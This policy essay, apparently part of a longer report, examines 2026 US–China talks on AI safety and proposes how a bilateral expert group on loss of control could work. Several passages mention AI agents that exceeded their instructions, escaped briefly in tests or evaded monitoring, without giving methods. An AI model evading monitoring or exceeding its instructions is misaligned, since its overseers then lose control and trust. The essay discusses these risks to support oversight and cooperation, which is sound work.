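Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese record, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Moneycontrol's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) reports that he made a similar appeal at the White House in September. Xinhua attributes the November remark to Xi alone, and the only agreement it lists is to draw up an action plan for the two countries' relationship.

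Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's report. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day he told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. The two positions are compatible if he thinks of the guardrails as voluntary or purely bilateral, but he did not say so.

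Bessent added the agreement on military decisions the next day. In AsiaOne's report, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", which is a much narrower promise. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes neither version. More than a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

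There is no public sign that the separate exchange due in November took place. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio mentioned conversations "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later the governments had still not given a date. On 24 November, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. By 5 December neither government appears to have named participants or published a result. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the Shenzhen summit, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue, as the exchange. Either way, the dialogue has produced no public text that an expert group could build on.

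### Does any joint text acknowledge loss of control?

The two governments do not appear to have issued a joint text on AI, only separate statements about the same meetings. The September statements refer to "risks" and "incidents", which could cover misuse by criminals as easily as a system that escapes its operators' control.

Xi's call for human control comes closest to US–China recognition of loss-of-control risk, but it is one leader's aim. A leader can have that aim and believe that existing methods already achieve it. The understanding Bessent described covers military decisions, not whether people could stop a civilian system that resisted them.

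The leaders have therefore taken positions before their scientists have agreed on a finding. That need not be a problem, since governments adopted the 1.5°C goal in Paris three years before the IPCC reported on what it would involve. The two governments could similarly use the AI dialogue to ask experts what it would take to keep advanced AI under human control, and how much of that anyone can do today. Chinese officials could hardly call the question hostile, since it comes from Xi's own words. It is also compatible with Trump's undefined guardrails, because experts could report which safeguards have worked without recommending any.

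The drawback is that delegates would have a leader's wording to defend. A Chinese-language Caixin headline gives Xi's appeal with the verb *quebao*, which can mean either "ensure" or "guarantee". A translator could easily use the same verb in the sample sentence, "current methods cannot guarantee that advanced AI stays under human control", which would then read like a denial of Xi's words. A Chinese delegation would find it easier to approve "ensuring that advanced AI stays under human control will require better methods than those now available". The scientific content is nearly the same, though an American delegate might call the new wording a disguised request for research funding.

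### Two agendas for the dialogue

The state-media account Yuyuan Tantian published the fullest public discussion of what China might want, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), on 2 October. It had spoken to people on both sides, including someone connected with the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been short in September and that the governments planned to take up specifics in November. Its list of what China might want is informed commentary, not an official agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent set out American expectations.

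| Subject | Yuyuan Tantian | Bessent |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying risks | Define "major risk" and decide which model behaviors count as serious loss of control | Not in the reported agenda |
| Incidents | Decide which events to report, how quickly, what to share, and what happens if a side fails to report | Set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents |
| Testing before release | Not mentioned | Exchange best practices |
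| Human authority | Not mentioned | Exchange best practices for keeping human judgment in command |
| Participation | Give China a full part and let more countries be heard | Not in the reported agenda |

They overlap only on incidents, where Yuyuan Tantian wants obligations and Bessent describes a telephone line. A channel for "serious incidents" cannot work until both sides know what "serious" means. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites an argument by Christopher LaRoche that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical event for an attack. Washington therefore has a practical reason to want a threshold for using the hotline Bessent describes, even if it has little interest in a philosophical definition of loss of control.

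The 2026 incidents show how much about incident reporting remains to be settled. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four cases, so a reporting deadline that began with the event could expire before anyone knew about it. The British institute's worst case involved an American model, a British test and a volunteer's software project. It is unclear whether the United States should have told China about that case, or whether either country should have expected Britain to do so.

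### How an expert group could work

Neither government appears to have proposed a joint expert group, so its design is still undecided. The two officials who lead the dialogue could start it with a one-page mandate. The group would first write a severity scale for the incident channel and test it on known cases. It would then draft five or six findings about how AI agents have exceeded their instructions and which safeguards stopped them. The mandate should exclude policy recommendations, military systems, chips and any ranking of the two countries' models. It should also describe the systems it covers instead of naming them, for example as "systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision", so that Washington can call them SI and Beijing AI.

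The mandate should also define what approval means, so that neither government can later issue a blanket disclaimer, as the United States did in 2018.

Twelve scientists would be enough for the group. Each government could nominate ten of its own researchers and let the other government choose six of them. A government could still nominate ten loyalists, but the other side would see the list and could refuse to start. Each team should include at least one person who doubts that loss of control is likely, since a text written only by worried scientists would be easy to dismiss. Company employees could give evidence but not help write the text. Officials should sit in delegations separate from the scientists, unlike in Geneva in 1958, where a senior Soviet diplomat sat on the experts' team.

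#### Evidence both sides can examine

The group should base its most confident findings on evidence that scientists from both countries can check, such as published transcripts, published experiments and downloadable models. The scientists could choose a few downloadable models from each country and agree on the test scenarios and what counts as harm before any testing begins. Each team could then run the tests separately on its own computers. Agreeing on definitions first would avoid what happened with Claude Mythos 5.1, where two teams reported very different rates because they had measured different things.

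Companies and governments could also submit results that outsiders cannot repeat. The group would label these as reported by whoever supplied them and would not give them a high confidence rating on that basis alone. Because the most capable systems are the hardest to examine from outside, its most confident findings would be about models that matter less. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests, in the EconoTimes report, that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information. Shared tests on public models would fit that description.

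#### Two languages, one text

The scientists should write each sentence in English and Chinese at the same time, rather than translating one version from the other. Someone outside the group would then translate each version into the other language, and the group would look for differences. Nobody did this in 1958, and the two sides later discovered that their texts described different seismographs.

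The term "loss of control" would need particular care. Yuyuan Tantian asks which behaviors are *serious* loss of control, which implies that milder kinds exist. Under the stricter definition by Bengio and colleagues, loss of control is always serious. A Chinese delegate could accept that loss of control had already happened several times, meaning brief escapes, while an American delegate using the stricter definition denied that it had ever happened, even though they agreed on every fact. Giving each finding a grade on the severity scale would solve this.

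#### Approval, dissent and expiry

After about three months of testing and drafting, the governments would have a month to comment in writing. Two small delegations would then meet for three days with the scientists present. Both delegations would have to approve each sentence, and the scientists could reject any change the evidence did not support. Including a month to choose the experts, the process would take about five months. At the pace the UN panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would roughly double in that time, so the delegates would need a short list of new results before they met.

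A scientist who disagreed with a finding could add a signed note giving reasons. Governments should not be able to add such notes, because a sentence that only one of them accepts is not a joint finding. If the delegations failed to agree on a sentence, the scientists could publish it under their own names in a separate document marked as not approved. The record should not name the government that objected. Naming it would make a refusal more embarrassing, but with only two governments, it would also turn each rejected sentence into a public accusation, and either side might stop attending.

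Every approved sentence would lapse after a year unless both governments renewed it. An alert through the incident channel would trigger an earlier review of any sentence it affected, and a notice would stay beside that sentence until the scientists reported. These rules would stop either government from keeping an outdated reassurance in force by refusing to meet, which would otherwise be the main danger in a text with two signatories.

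### A veto held by two and a veto held by nearly 200

Two governments raise fewer objections than the IPCC's 195 members. If each delegation independently had a 95% chance of accepting a sentence, two delegations would both accept it about 90% of the time. Thirty delegations, roughly the number that take an active part in an IPCC session, would all accept it only about 21% of the time.

The IPCC does far better than 21% because its members' decisions are not independent. A government that finds itself alone against a hundred others usually gives way or accepts a footnote, and the text passes with nearly everyone's support. In a bilateral session, the objector is never outnumbered, and there is no Kenyan delegate to embarrass it into yielding or British delegate to propose a compromise word such as "discernible." Either government can also block the text without objecting, because the meeting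 cannot happen if it stays away.

A veto would also be more useful for bargaining in a US–China group than in the IPCC. An IPCC member that offered to drop its objection in return for a trade concession would need to find a government able to grant it, and the other governments would be watching. China and the United States each control things the other badly wants, so either could try to exchange its consent for them.

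A chair from a third country, perhaps a scientist from Singapore, could propose wording without having a vote. This would restore some of the benefits of negotiating among many countries, although a chair can't make a government feel outnumbered. Publishing the unapproved sentences would put more pressure on a reluctant government, because it couldn't keep a sentence secret by blocking it.

### Secrecy, spying and unrelated bargains

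Security officials could object that any serious discussion of control would disclose secrets. For example, a detailed list of the ways AI agents have evaded monitoring would help anyone trying to build an agent that does so. The group could publish its conclusion and withhold the method, as security researchers often do, but readers would then have to trust the scientists. Secrecy would do little harm for findings about the limits of existing methods, because so much has already been published about them.

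Espionage is a more serious worry, and the political climate makes it worse. In November, US officials faced questions about spying allegations involving Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and a Chinese national. China's foreign ministry called the allegations "groundless", and Bessent said they had not come up in Shenzhen. American researchers might reasonably worry that a year of meetings with Chinese counterparts would look bad in their next security review. Written permission from both governments would protect them somewhat. Meeting in a third country, exchanging only files that both security services had cleared, and using no company computers would limit what anyone could steal.

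Those measures would not prevent people from learning from each other. An American who explained how to design a good test would give Chinese laboratories useful knowledge, and Bessent regards Chinese progress as a danger in itself. Seth (2026) reported this view in June in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, and in November Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Yet he also expects to exchange best practices for testing, so Washington has already accepted some of this risk. The group could reduce it by studying whether people can control AI systems and avoiding work on how to make those systems better at hacking or biology.

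The hardest objection is that the two governments could use approval of the group's findings as a bargaining chip. The negotiators who deal with AI also deal with tariffs and rare earths. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the remaining disputes. Beijing could make its approval of a finding depend on chip licenses, or Washington could withhold its own during a dispute over soybeans. A finding approved in exchange for a concession would be weak evidence of what the approving government believed, because the other government would know it had made the concession to get that approval.

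Moving the expert group out of the trade talks would protect it best, but the group would lose the only channel that meets regularly and has the leaders' attention. A reasonable compromise would be for trade officials to sign the mandate but leave approval of the text to other officials named by both governments, on a date fixed in advance and well away from any summit. The next opportunity to sign a mandate is the leaders' fourth meeting of the year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.
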